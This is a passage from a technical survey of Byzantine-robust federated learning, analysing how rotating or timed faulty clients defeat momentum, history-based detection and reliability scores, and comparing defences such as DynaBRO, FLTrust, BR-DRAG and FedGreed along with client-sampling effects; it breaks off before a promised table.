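A larger error takes longer to fade. If a fault leaves a client's momentum off by 1,000, the client needs 66 honest rounds to bring the error below 1 at β = 0.9, and 688 at β = 0.99.

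The server's aggregation rule cannot distinguish a recovering client from a faulty one, so the effective number of faulty clients exceeds f. Suppose five of 100 clients are faulty at a time, a new five take over every ten rounds, and β = 0.99. By round 100, fifty clients have been faulty at some point, and the momentum of each still contains at least 40% of the error from its faulty period. Half of the momentums are now bad even though only five clients were ever faulty at once, and that is too many for any rule that requires an honest majority.

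This depends on where the error is stored. If an attacker changes only the messages a client sends and not its memory, the client's own average stays clean, and the client recovers as soon as the attack ends. Reinstalling the software also clears the average, although the client then starts again with a noisy one. The error persists when a fault, such as a stretch of bad sensor readings, corrupts the stored momentum and then ends unnoticed.

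### Three clients taking turns

Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack that uses this delay as efficiently as possible. Exactly one of three clients is faulty in each round. The attacker moves to the next client every 1/(3(1 − β)) rounds, so it returns to each client after 1/(1 − β) rounds, before the momentum has recovered.

The attacker chooses a direction v and tries to add it to every client's momentum. When it takes over a client, it first adds an error to that client's gradient large enough to bring the error in the momentum up to v. In each later round it adds v to the gradient, which exactly replaces the part of the momentum error that fades. Once the attacker leaves the client, the error shrinks by a factor of β per round until the attacker returns.

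With β = 5/6, each turn lasts two rounds and a full cycle lasts six. The table shows the error in each momentum, as a multiple of v, once the cycle is under way. Bold marks the faulty client.

| Round of the cycle | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | **1** | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.83 | **1** | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.69 | **1** | 0.48 | 0.69 |
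| 5 | 0.58 | 0.83 | **1** | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.69 | **1** | 0.69 |

If client 1 were always faulty, the errors would be v, 0 and 0, and the median error would be 0. When the clients take turns being faulty, the median error is always at least 0.69v. Every client's error is always at least 0.48v, and Dorfman and colleagues show that this holds for every β of at least 5/6. Another aggregation rule would not help, because all three momentums are wrong in the same direction. The attacker can also make v arbitrarily large.

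The error at the start of each turn is large, about 49 times v for β = 0.99. The server could easily spot it in a gradient, but the clients send only their momentums.

The attack needs the faulty client to change 3(1 − β)T times. With the usual choice of 1 − β close to 1/√T, that is about 3√T changes, or 300 in 10,000 rounds, so the faulty client stays the same from one round to the next 97% of the time.

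Dorfman and colleagues ran the attack on a bowl-shaped loss with two parameters for 3,000 rounds, using either the mean or the median. They tried β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995, for which the attacker changed clients in 999, 90 and 45 rounds respectively. They repeated each run with 20 random seeds. With switching, the loss levelled off above its minimum for every β, and a larger v left a larger error. When the first client was faulty throughout, they saw no clear link between the size of v and the final error.

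The runs confirm the calculation, but their setup is far from realistic. The attacker knows β, times its moves to match it, and controls a third of the clients at any moment. For larger populations, Dorfman and colleagues suggest dividing the clients into three groups that take turns being faulty, so the attacker still needs to control a third of them at a time.

An attacker that moves faster can succeed with a smaller share of the clients. Suppose β = 0.99 and the attacker controls one of ten equal groups at a time, moving to the next every 13 rounds. The five most recently released groups have been honest for at most 65 rounds, so their momentums still carry at least 52% of v. Together with the currently faulty group, they make up 60% of the clients, so the median is off by at least 0.52v. Controlling a tenth of the clients at a time is therefore enough to bias the majority, provided the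 attacker can reach every group in turn.

### Running totals and the saved-up burst

Momentum methods rely on the aggregation rule to handle faulty clients. Other methods use the clients' history to try to identify the faulty ones and exclude them. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) introduced ByzantineSGD, which keeps two running averages for each client, starting from the first round.

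The first is the average of all the gradients the client has sent so far. After k rounds, an honest client's average should differ from the average true gradient by at most about 1/√k times the largest possible noise. A client whose average differs by more than that must be faulty, and the server removes it permanently.

Some faulty clients can pass this test and still do damage by timing their errors. The second average therefore uses each gradient's inner product with xₖ − x₀, the model's movement since the start, to check whether the client's errors line up with that movement. Honest clients pass both tests with high probability. Alistarh and colleagues proved that faulty clients that also pass both can do only negligible harm if the loss is convex, the noise is bounded and fewer than half of the clients are faulty.

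Both tests cover the whole run, so a client that behaves well early on can make large errors later without failing them. The sum of an honest client's errors grows like √k over k rounds, reaching about 100 times the noise of a single gradient after 10,000 rounds. A client that has behaved well until then can be off by five times that noise for 20 rounds in a row and stay within the limit. Those 20 rounds hardly matter if the loss is convex and the goal is a good average over the whole run, but a neural network may not recover from them.

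Allen-Zhu and colleagues built such an attack against the method. Four of ten clients behaved honestly except during five consecutive passes through the training data, when they multiplied their gradients by −5, and the method did not detect them. The average of six honest gradients and four of these is (6 − 20)/10 = −1.4 times the true gradient, so the server moved in the wrong direction at 1.4 times the normal speed.

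The damage depended on when the burst came. Early in training, when steps were large, the network's parameters diverged within one pass. After the first reduction in step size, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within one pass. After the second reduction, it fell to 11% within two passes and never recovered above 40%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ByzantineSGD, which has no guarantees for non-convex losses, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

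This attack works with a fixed faulty set, but a changing one makes it easier, because an attacker that captures a client late in training inherits the good record that client earned while it was honest. If the server removes clients permanently, an attacker that moves to new clients whenever its old ones are expelled can also eventually get half of the population expelled, even though most of those clients are honest again.

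### Windows and resets

SafeguardSGD, the method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues described earlier, limits how much a client's past behavior can count, because its sums reset to zero in each new window. It uses two windows of different lengths and removes a client whose sum is too far from the others in either window. In the experiments, the windows lasted one and six passes through the data, or about 500 and 3,000 rounds.

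The method caught all four faulty clients within 150 rounds when they used "A Little Is Enough", and training reached about 92% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own thresholds. In this attack, the faulty clients sent the true gradient with its sign reversed and its length cut to 60%, and the method caught none of them. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When the faulty clients cut the length to 70% instead, the method caught some of them, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly fell.

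The basic form of SafeguardSGD removes clients permanently. The version with resets readmits everyone at the end of a long window. If it takes 150 rounds to catch the faulty clients again and the window lasts 3,000 rounds, they influence training about 5% of the time, which is a modest drawback given that recovered clients can rejoin.

A change in the middle of a window is more dangerous. Suppose the server has removed the four faulty clients out of ten, and the attacker then releases them and captures four others. The server now uses updates from six clients, four of which are faulty, while four honest clients remain excluded until the next reset. The attacker has never controlled more than 40% of all clients, but it now controls two thirds of those the server uses. The newly captured clients also keep the sums they accumulated while honest, so they can send strongly corrupted updates for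 a while before the server can detect them from their sums.

Shorter windows reduce the wait but give the sums less time to separate. With windows of 50 rounds, a method that needs up to 150 rounds to detect faulty clients might never detect them.

### Reliability scores and predicted updates

Other methods use history less formally. Adaptive Federated Averaging, which Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu proposed in 2019, first discards updates that look bad compared with the others in the same round. It then uses the results to estimate how likely each client is to send a good update, and blocks clients for which this estimate is too low.

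Suppose the server uses a simplified version of such a score. It counts each client's good and bad rounds and blocks the client once there is at least a 95% probability that its bad rounds are more likely than its good ones. Starting from a uniform prior, the server blocks a new client that sends only bad updates after four rounds. A client that starts sending bad updates after 100 good rounds can send about 125 of them before the server blocks it.

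The server still discards any of those 125 updates that it identifies as bad, so the delay alone may do little harm. An update hidden in the noise is worse, because it passes the test and improves the client's score. Once the server blocks a client, it receives no more updates from that client and so cannot detect whether the client has recovered.

Li and colleagues proposed a spatial-temporal method in 2021 for clients whose behaviour varies over time. In each round, the server groups the updates by similarity and excludes those that look wrong. It then uses momentum from earlier rounds to predict the next update and adjusts the learning rate accordingly, which should reduce the effect of a sudden attack.

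A prediction about the course of training doesn't depend on which clients were faulty before, so exchanging one faulty client for another would not corrupt it the way it corrupts a score. A small, steady push would corrupt it, though, by gradually becoming part of what the server predicts. Li and colleagues support their claim with experiments on four public datasets, which is weaker evidence than a guarantee covering every way the faulty set might change.

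### How long to remember

The table compares how far back each method's history goes. The lengths for worker momentum, SafeguardSGD and ByzantineSGD come from a comparison by Dorfman and colleagues, who added their own method, DynaBRO. It keeps its history short by averaging gradients within a round. The figures for 10,000 rounds leave out constant factors, so they show only orders of magnitude.

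| Method | What it remembers | Length of history | For T = 10,000 | A client that recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | nothing | 1 round | 1 | counts as honest at once |
| DynaBRO | several gradients from one round | about log T gradients on average | about 10 | counts as honest from the next round |
| Worker momentum | a running average for each client | about √T rounds | 100 | carries a fading error |
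| SafeguardSGD with resets | sums for each client within a window | about T^(5/8) rounds | about 320 | stays out until the next reset |
| ByzantineSGD | averages for each client since the start | T rounds | 10,000 | stays out for good |
| Adaptive Federated Averaging | a reliability estimate for each client | all rounds so far | up to 10,000 | stays out if already blocked |

A longer memory makes smaller steady faults detectable but takes longer to forget old ones. Over R rounds, a steady push of size p adds up to pR, while noise with standard deviation σ per round adds up to about σ√R. The total push therefore exceeds three standard deviations of the accumulated noise when p is above about 3σ/√R. This threshold is 0.3σ for a memory of 100 rounds and 0.03σ for one of 10,000 rounds. However, a memory of R rounds takes roughly R rounds to forget a fault.

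If the faulty set changes every K rounds, a memory much longer than K mixes honest and faulty behaviour from the same client. With a memory of about K rounds, the server avoids most of this mixing but cannot detect pushes much smaller than σ/√K. Only small pushes stay hidden when K is 1,000, but when K is 1, the lower bound applies to every method.

The two risks come from different kinds of fault. Only a deliberate attacker or an unlucky fault, such as a slightly miscalibrated sensor, produces a steady bias hidden in the noise. A crash or a garbled message is usually obvious in the round where it happens, so a server can reject it without any history. But an ordinary fault can corrupt a stored momentum or get a client expelled just as well as an attack can. If machines often fail and recover, and a patient attacker is unlikely, a short memory is probably the safer choice.

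## Defences that judge each round without a long history

A server needs many gradients from a client to detect a small, steady bias, but it can request them all in one round, computed at the current model, and discard them when the round ends. If the fault then moves to another client, the server has no old record for it to corrupt.

Dorfman and colleagues estimate that reducing bias in the obvious way, by averaging many gradients in every round, would require roughly T gradients per client per round, or about T² over a run of T rounds. For 1,024 rounds, that is more than a million gradients per client. Their method, DynaBRO, reduces bias by a similar amount with about 16 gradients per round on average.

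### How DynaBRO works

DynaBRO uses multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that corrects many cheap estimates with a few expensive ones. Write A(k) for the output of a robust aggregation rule when each client sends the average of k gradients. A round has four steps:

1. The server draws a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
2. Each client computes 2^J gradients at the current model, using fresh examples. It sends one single gradient, the average of half of them and the average of all of them.
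3. The server applies the aggregation rule to each of the three sets separately, which gives A(1), A(2^J/2) and A(2^J).
4. The server updates the model with A(1) + 2^J · (A(2^J) − A(2^J/2)). If 2^J is larger than T, it uses only A(1), and the clients need only one gradient each.

The multiplier 2^J exactly offsets the probability of drawing J. For example, the server draws J = 3 in one round out of eight and multiplies that correction by eight. On average, each correction therefore counts once, and for T = 1,024 the expected update is

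A(1) + [A(2) − A(1)] + [A(4) − A(2)] + … + [A(1,024) − A(512)] = A(1,024).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the update has the same bias as if every client had averaged 1,024 gradients, although clients rarely compute that many.

In the earlier example, four of ten clients hid a push of 0.3σ in the noise, which moved the median by about 0.25σ. When each client averages 2^J gradients, the noise shrinks by a factor of √(2^J), and the push must shrink by the same factor to stay hidden. The table shows the median's remaining error and the computation each level requires.

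| Level J | Probability | Gradients in the two larger batches | Contribution to the average cost | Median's error with 2^J gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 | 0.18σ |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1.5 | 0.13σ |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 1.5 | 0.09σ |
| … | … | … | 1.5 each | … |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 + 512 = 1,536 | 1.5 | 0.008σ |

The ten levels contribute 15 gradients, and the single gradient for A(1) brings the total to 16. In general, the average number of gradients is at most 1 + 1.5 · log₂ T. If clients reuse the same gradients for all three averages, the number for T = 1,024 falls to about 10.

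This makes the update noisier, because the server multiplies some small differences by large numbers. Its variance grows in proportion to log T, but the server can average this noise out by taking smaller steps.

For a fixed faulty set, DynaBRO's convergence rate matches that of worker momentum up to a factor of √(log T).

### Changes during a round

If the faulty set changes only between rounds, even after every round, the analysis and its guarantee stay the same, because nothing carries over from one round to the next. A change during a round is more serious. Dorfman and colleagues give the example of data poisoning, where a client computes some gradients on clean examples and others on contaminated ones. They call a round dynamic if the set of honest clients changes between gradient computations within that round.

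In a dynamic round, a single bad gradient can spoil a client's average, and the server may multiply the resulting error by up to T. DynaBRO therefore includes a fail-safe filter. The server uses the correction only if the two larger batches give similar results, meaning that

‖A(2^J) − A(2^J/2)‖ ≤ (1 + √2) · C · M · √γ / √(2^J).

Otherwise it uses A(1). M is the largest possible distance between a stochastic gradient and the true one, γ = 2κ + 1/n, and C = √(8 · ln(16n²T)). The filter is loose enough that it almost never rejects a correction when the faulty set stays the same throughout the round.

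The limit is also loose in absolute terms. With 17 clients and 1,024 rounds, it is 0.84M√γ at the top level, while the noise in an honest client's average of 1,024 gradients is typically at most 0.03M. The filter therefore caps the damage an attacker can do, but at a level well above this noise.

Let Q be the number of dynamic rounds and Δ the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the convergence bound is

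average of ‖∇F‖² over the rounds ≤ M · √(LΔγ/T) + M²γ · Q/T.

The first term is the usual rate for a fixed faulty set. The second term is no larger as long as Q is at most of order √(T/γ). Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term, and the second also halves if the number of dynamic rounds doubles.

If the faulty set changes during a fixed fraction of rounds, the number of these dynamic rounds, Q, eventually exceeds this limit. If 1% of rounds are dynamic, Q exceeds √T once training lasts more than 10,000 rounds, and the second term leaves an error floor of order 0.01M²γ. Long rounds are also more likely to be dynamic, since a client computing 1,024 gradients has more time to fail than one computing two.

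The bound shows how the error scales but gives little information about its actual size. For 17 clients and 10,000 rounds, the full formula adds about 3M²γ for every dynamic round, so even one such round makes the guarantee very weak.

### The impossibility result

DynaBRO is consistent with the result by Karimireddy and colleagues that no method can converge if the faulty set changes in every round, because that result assumes each client sends one noisy gradient per round. In DynaBRO, a client can send an average of many gradients computed while the faulty set stays the same.

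In the earlier example with 200 clients, the server cannot distinguish between two situations from single gradients. In situation A, every client is honest and occasionally reports x − 5. In situation B, 48 faulty clients, redrawn every round, imitate those reports.

Now suppose the faulty set stays fixed while each client averages 1,024 gradients. In situation A, the averages cluster around x − 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. In situation B, the 152 honest clients all send exactly x, so the median is right in B and very nearly right in A. But if the attacker in B can change which clients are faulty after every gradient, each client's average is about x − 0.2, as in A, and the server can no longer tell the two situations apart.

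The impossibility result therefore applies to DynaBRO when the faulty set changes from one gradient to the next. Nearly all rounds are then dynamic, and the second term of the bound no longer shrinks. The theorem's √T limit applies only to changes within rounds, but the abstract by Dorfman and colleagues describes it as a limit on identity changes across rounds, which makes the method seem weaker than it is.

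### What the attacker must not know

The guarantee does not cover an adversary that sees the current gradients before choosing the faulty clients. The proof assumes that the average of the honest gradients is unbiased, but such an adversary can bias it by choosing which clients stay honest. Averaging more gradients reduces that bias, but an adversary that sees both of the larger batches can pick clients to make one result high and the other low, so the errors at different levels no longer cancel.

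Even with a fixed faulty set, faulty clients can prevent this cancellation if they know J. The server uses an average of 512 gradients as the larger batch when J = 9 and as the smaller batch when J = 10. These two uses cancel only if A(512) has the same expected value in both cases, as the proof assumes. But a client has to know J to compute the right number of gradients, so a faulty client can adapt its messages to J.

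In the example with ten clients, the four faulty ones could always push the larger batch up and the smaller one down. Each push would still be hidden in the noise, so the filter would let it through. For T = 1,024, the expected error would be about 1.4σ, more than five times the error of the median without DynaBRO.

A server could prevent this by requesting the gradients in instalments without revealing whether more requests will follow. A faulty client would then have to send its first 512 gradients before knowing whether its batch will be the larger or the smaller one.

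### The median-filtered mean

DynaBRO works with any (f, κ)-robust rule, but Dorfman and colleagues also propose their own rule, the median-filtered mean. The server sets a distance τ and looks for an update that has more than half of all updates within τ/2 of it. It then averages every update within τ of that one. If no update qualifies, the server uses zero as the aggregate.

The seven clients from before have five honest values of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 and two faulty values of 10. With τ = 1, the value 1.0 can serve as the centre because five of the seven values lie within 0.5 of it. The server averages the five values within 1 of the centre and gets 1.02, which is exactly the average of the honest values.

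The rule is not (f, κ)-robust. If five honest clients send 0 and two faulty ones send 0.75, the server averages all seven and gets 0.21, although the honest updates have no spread. But the server averages only updates near the centre, so a small number of faulty ones can move the average only slightly. If M is known and τ matches it, the squared error caused by faulty clients is of order (f/n)², while for an (f, κ)-robust rule it is at best of order f/n.

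This advantage matters mainly when few clients are faulty. With five faulty clients out of 100, the constants in the proofs make the guarantees for the median-filtered mean and the trimmed mean about the same.

The server doesn't need to know f to use the rule, and with an adaptive step size it doesn't need to know the smoothness L either. The step size depends on the lengths of all past updates, which is a long history, but not one of individual clients. However, this combination tolerates fewer dynamic rounds before the rate worsens, on the order of √(((f/n)² + 1/n) · T). Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether adapting to unknown quantities always makes a method less tolerant of changes.

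### Experiments with changing faults

One of the two main experiments used a sign-flip attack, in which each faulty client computes a gradient and sends its negative. The other used an inner-product manipulation attack, in which all faulty clients send the honest clients' average multiplied by a small negative number, here −0.1. The aim is to make the server's update point away from the true gradient, so that their inner product is negative.

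The second attack works best when the honest gradients are noisy. Suppose five honest clients send −2, −1, 0.2, 1.5 and 2.3, which average 0.2, and two faulty clients both send −0.02. The median of all seven values is −0.02, which has the wrong sign, and the faulty values do not look extreme.

In their first experiment, Dorfman and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 17 clients. Eight clients were faulty at any time, and they drew a new eight at random every K rounds, with K set to 5, 10, 20 or 100. In one further setting, the faulty set never changed. The faulty clients flipped the signs of their updates, and the server combined the clients' updates using the trimmed mean.

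DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every K, while worker momentum became less accurate as K fell. With β = 0.99, which averages over about 100 rounds, momentum failed at K = 100. With β = 0.9, which averages over about 10 rounds, it still did well at K = 20 and was slightly more accurate than DynaBRO at K = 100. When the faulty set changed more than once per averaging window, momentum was about as accurate as random guessing.

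One would expect this if the flipped gradients enter the clients' running averages. Over a long period, each client is honest 9/17 of the time and faulty 8/17 of the time, so its running average shrinks to about 1/17 of the true gradient. This happens to every client's average, and no aggregation rule can fix it.

A second test on the same task used the "A Little Is Enough" attack and the geometric median. The trend was similar but less severe. Momentum with β = 0.9 still did reasonably well at K = 5.

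The other main experiment used CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the inner-product manipulation attack and median aggregation. In each round, each client had a fixed chance of becoming faulty for a set number of rounds, with at most 18 faulty at once. The average shares of faulty clients in the table follow from these settings and depend on whether a client could turn faulty again before recovering.

| Chance of turning faulty per round | Rounds spent faulty | Average share of faulty clients | Most accurate method |
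|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 10% | momentum (β = 0.9), slightly |
| 1% | 50 | 33–40% | DynaBRO, clearly |
| 5% | 10 | 33–40% | DynaBRO, clearly |

In the last two settings, more than half the clients were faulty at once in a noticeable number of rounds, which no guarantee for these rules covers. Dorfman and colleagues report similar results with at most 12 faulty clients out of 25, so those rounds alone do not explain DynaBRO's advantage. Plain gradient descent also did much worse than DynaBRO in these two settings, although it has no memory to corrupt, so averaging more gradients within a round probably helped as well.

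All methods computed the same total number of gradients, and each result is an average over five runs. The experimenters capped J at 7, so DynaBRO used an average of about seven batches per client per round if clients reuse gradients, while the other methods used one. If K counts each method's own rounds, as the description suggests, the faulty set changed about seven times less often per gradient under DynaBRO, which favours it in the comparison. DynaBRO's initial step size was also five times larger in both main experiments, though not in the second MNIST test.

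None of the experiments used the fail-safe filter. The faulty set changed only between rounds, so there were no dynamic rounds for the filter to handle, and the part of the theorem about dynamic rounds remains untested.

The theory also assumes that all clients draw from the same data, since extra gradients reduce noise but not heterogeneity. Dorfman and colleagues say that applying DynaBRO directly to clients with heterogeneous data gives suboptimal bounds. The noise must also have a known upper limit M, which the server needs for the filter, although Dorfman and colleagues expect the proof to extend to light-tailed noise.

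### Scoring updates against the server's own data

Another way to avoid a long history is to give the server some trusted data of its own. The server can then check each update directly, even when most clients in a round are faulty.

Two methods established this approach. Zeno, proposed in 2018 by the researchers behind *Phocas*, estimates how much each update would lower the loss on a few examples held by the server. It subtracts a penalty for the update's length and averages the updates with the best scores. FLTrust, from 2020, compares directions instead. The server computes an update r from its own data and scores each client's update g by the cosine of the angle between them,

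score = max(0, cos(g, r)).

It then rescales every update to the length of r, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a very long one. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores, with a score of zero for any update that points away from r.

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent method that uses the loss, designed for rounds with as few as one honest client. Each client returns a trained model, and the server ranks the models by their loss on its own data. The server starts with the best model and adds the next to the average as long as this lowers the loss.

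Suppose the server's data average 9.8 in the one-parameter example. Three honest clients return 8, 9 and 11, and a faulty one returns 428. The loss is half the squared distance from 9.8, so the model 9 has the lowest loss, 0.32. Averaging it with 11 gives 10 and lowers the loss to 0.02. Including 8 in the average would raise the loss to 0.11, so the server stops at 10 without trying 428. It also leaves out the honest client that returned 8.

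FedGreed's result always does at least as well on the server's data as the best honest client's model. This holds whichever clients the attacker corrupts, even if the attacker sees their models first, though such an attacker may leave only the worst honest client uncorrupted. Kritharakis and colleagues report that FedGreed beat the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum in most scenarios, in tests with up to 80% of clients faulty. The attackers either swapped the labels in their data or added random noise, and they did not coordinate. The paper claims that the error is bounded but omits the proof.

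BR-DRAG, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, developed from the same idea as FLTrust, corrects updates instead of discarding them. The server first rescales g to the length of r. It then replaces it with a mixture of the two,

v = (1 − λ) · (‖r‖/‖g‖) · g + λ · r, where λ = c · (1 − cos(g, r)),

and takes a plain average of the corrected updates. The experiments used c = 0.5. The table shows what happens to updates in different directions if r has length 1.

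| Angle between g and r | Score in FLTrust | BR-DRAG: part along r | BR-DRAG: part at right angles to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With c = 0.5, the part along r is (1 + cos²(g, r))/2 times the length of r, so it is always at least half as long as r. An update in exactly the opposite direction to r becomes r. Every client therefore helps move the model in the server's direction, whatever it sends.

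The most effective attack on this rule is to send an update that points 60° away from r. If 60% of clients send this same update and the rest agree with r, the server's step points about 27° away from r.

Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients holding different data, ten of which took part in each round. The server held 3,000 examples. With 30% of clients flipping signs on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust at two levels of data heterogeneity. It kept converging when 60% of clients were attackers, while two methods based on the geometric median deteriorated badly. It remained stable under the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, which keep faulty updates within the usual distances between honest ones.

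Sign flipping is an easy test for BR-DRAG because, when c = 0.5, reversing a client's update does not change the corrected update's component along r. The comparison with FLTrust is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues' experiments use a formula for FLTrust that keeps each update's original length, although they elsewhere describe FLTrust as rescaling it. In a further test, BR-DRAG's own correction did better than a version of BR-DRAG that used FLTrust's scores. But that version divided by the number of clients instead of the sum of the scores, so its steps were shorter than those of a weighted average.

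Their theorem holds for any share of attackers, provided that honest updates agree with the server's direction on average. It also sets conditions on c that depend on how many clients are malicious and what they send, which a server would not normally know.

### Why changing identities need not matter

These scores depend only on the current model, the current update and the server's data, so a client that recovers counts as honest in the next round, and an attacker that captures a client gains nothing from that client's good record.

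The impossibility result for changing faulty sets does not apply either, because it assumes that the server learns about the loss only from the clients. In the example with 200 clients, a server with its own representative data would find an average gradient of about x − 0.2 in situation A and x in situation B.

There is little direct evidence, however, of how these defences perform when the set of faulty clients changes. Xiao and colleagues kept the same attackers throughout training, and only client sampling changed which of them took part in a round. Kritharakis and colleagues' model allows the attacked clients to change from round to round, as long as the changes are deterministic. These methods still seem not to have been tested with faulty clients redrawn at different rates, as DynaBRO was on MNIST. The logic is simple enough that such a test is unlikely to produce a surprise, provided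 the score really uses no history.

### When the server's data are unrepresentative

A server that judges clients by its own data also passes on any bias in that data to the model. Suppose four honest clients have data that average 8, 9, 11 and 12, so the best model is 10, but the server's data average 9. At x = 9.5, the server's update points down towards 9. FLTrust gives the clients at 11 and 12 a score of zero because their updates point up. BR-DRAG with c = 0.5 turns all four updates into the server's own. Both methods settle at 9 instead of 10.

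This happens because both rescale every update to the length of r. As the model comes to fit the server's data, r shrinks to zero, and so does the influence of every client. The squared global gradient at x = 9 is 1, and this error remains even if no client is faulty. A trimmed mean with f set to zero would not have this error.

With one parameter, the clients contribute nothing to BR-DRAG's result. In a large network, many different models may fit the server's data, and the clients' sideways pushes can influence which one training reaches. It is unclear how much these pushes helped in the experiments, because no method in the comparison trained on the server's 3,000 examples alone. That would be an important baseline, especially with 60% attackers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, which is at most 1,500 per client on average, so the server had at least twice as much data as an average client.

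Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with worse server data. Accuracy fell when the server had fewer examples, when up to 10% of them were corrupted, and when three classes were missing. Even with three classes missing, BR-DRAG did better than their version of FLTrust with all classes present. With 5% of the examples corrupted, it was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data.

How the server gets its data matters more than how much it has. If it could draw m examples at random from all the clients' data, the expected squared error of its gradient at a given model would be (σ² + G²)/m. The error floor against an adversary that sees the gradients is of order ε(σ² + G²), where ε is the share of faulty clients. Ignoring constants, 20 random examples would match that floor at ε = 5%. A large network needs far more examples, because it can fit a small dataset almost perfectly and still do badly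 on other data.

Random examples are also hard to obtain because federated learning is meant to keep data on the clients. Xiao and colleagues suggest using data that an institution already owns, or samples that people agree to share and someone checks by hand. But people who share their messages may write differently from those who do not. If the server's examples for a phone keyboard came mostly from speakers of American English, honest updates from British speakers could receive low scores in every round.

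## When client sampling changes the share of faulty clients

Client sampling changes which faulty clients a server encounters in each round, even if the same clients are faulty throughout training. Aggregation rules tolerate a limited number of faulty clients in each round's sample. An operator can at best estimate the share of faulty clients in the whole population, and the share in a small sample can be very different.

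### How often a sample contains too many faulty clients

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are faulty and the server picks ten at random in each round. The number of faulty clients among the ten follows the hypergeometric distribution. The probability of exactly k is

P(k) = C(20, k) · C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The average is two, but the number varies a lot.

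| Faulty clients among the ten | Share of rounds | Expected number of rounds in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| more than 2 | 32% | 319 |
| more than 3 | 11% | 110 |
| more than 4 | 2.5% | 25 |
| more than 5 | 0.39% | 4 |

If the server sets its rule to tolerate two faulty clients, matching their share of the population, the sample contains more than two in almost a third of rounds. No rule can tolerate more than four faulty clients among ten. Faulty clients form a majority of six or more in only 0.39% of rounds, but the probability of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is 98%.

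Most of a convergence proof still holds under random sampling. If the honest clients stay the same, a random sample of them gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of their shared loss. But the proof also assumes that no round has more than f faulty clients, and this assumption fails under sampling. A single round with a faulty majority can be enough to ruin training, because that majority can move the median arbitrarily far.

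### Setting the tolerance too low or too high

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when a server sets its rule to tolerate f̂ faulty clients and the true number is f.

If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose seven honest clients send 1, three faulty ones send 1,000, and the server uses a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. The mean of the remaining five 1s and one 1,000 is 167.5, and the faulty clients could raise it further by sending larger values. The median, which doesn't use f̂, would still be 1. The paper proves that when f̂ is too low, training diverges for some losses at any constant step size.

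Setting f̂ too high also has a cost, even when every client is honest. Suppose six clients send 0 and four send 1. An (f, κ)-robust rule that tolerates four faulty clients must return 0, because the four could be faulty and the other six agree exactly. If all ten are honest, their average is 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16, or two thirds of the spread. More generally, the coefficient κ of such a rule is at least

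f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With ten clients, two of them faulty, this limit rises from 0.33 at f̂ = 2 to 0.6 at f̂ = 3 and 1 at f̂ = 4. The same fraction multiplies G² in the error floor, so setting f̂ above the actual number of faulty clients raises the floor most when clients' data differ a lot.

Chen, Zhang and Huang tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, all of which took part in every round. The server used the trimmed mean, and the faulty clients sent random noise. The table shows accuracy for several settings.

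| f̂ | No faulty clients, very different data | No faulty clients, similar data | Four faulty clients, very different data | Four faulty clients, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four faulty clients, setting f̂ one too low lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points. Setting it three too high lowered accuracy by 11 points when the clients' data were very different and by 2 when they were similar. When the number of faulty clients is uncertain, a server should therefore set f̂ too high rather than too low.

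With client sampling, any single setting of f̂ will usually be too high in some rounds and too low in others. When the server samples ten of the 100 clients, f̂ = 4 is higher than necessary in 89% of rounds and too low in 2.5%. The experiment doesn't show how much damage occasional rounds with more than f̂ faulty clients do, because its number of faulty clients never changed.

### How many clients to sample

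A larger sample resembles the population more closely. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah and colleagues calculate how large it has to be. Let q be the faulty share of the population and c the required probability that fewer than half of the sampled clients are faulty in every one of T rounds. A sufficient sample size is

ln(4T/(1 − c)) / D(1/2, q), rounded up, plus 2,

where D(a, q) = a · ln(a/q) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)). The function D measures how far a share of a is from the expected share q. If the formula gives more clients than there are, the server should use all of them.

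They also give a second, larger sample size, beyond which sampling more clients can reduce the error floor only by a constant factor. At that size, the sample's f/n can be of the same order as q. The table applies both formulas to a very large population, with 1,000 rounds and c = 99%.

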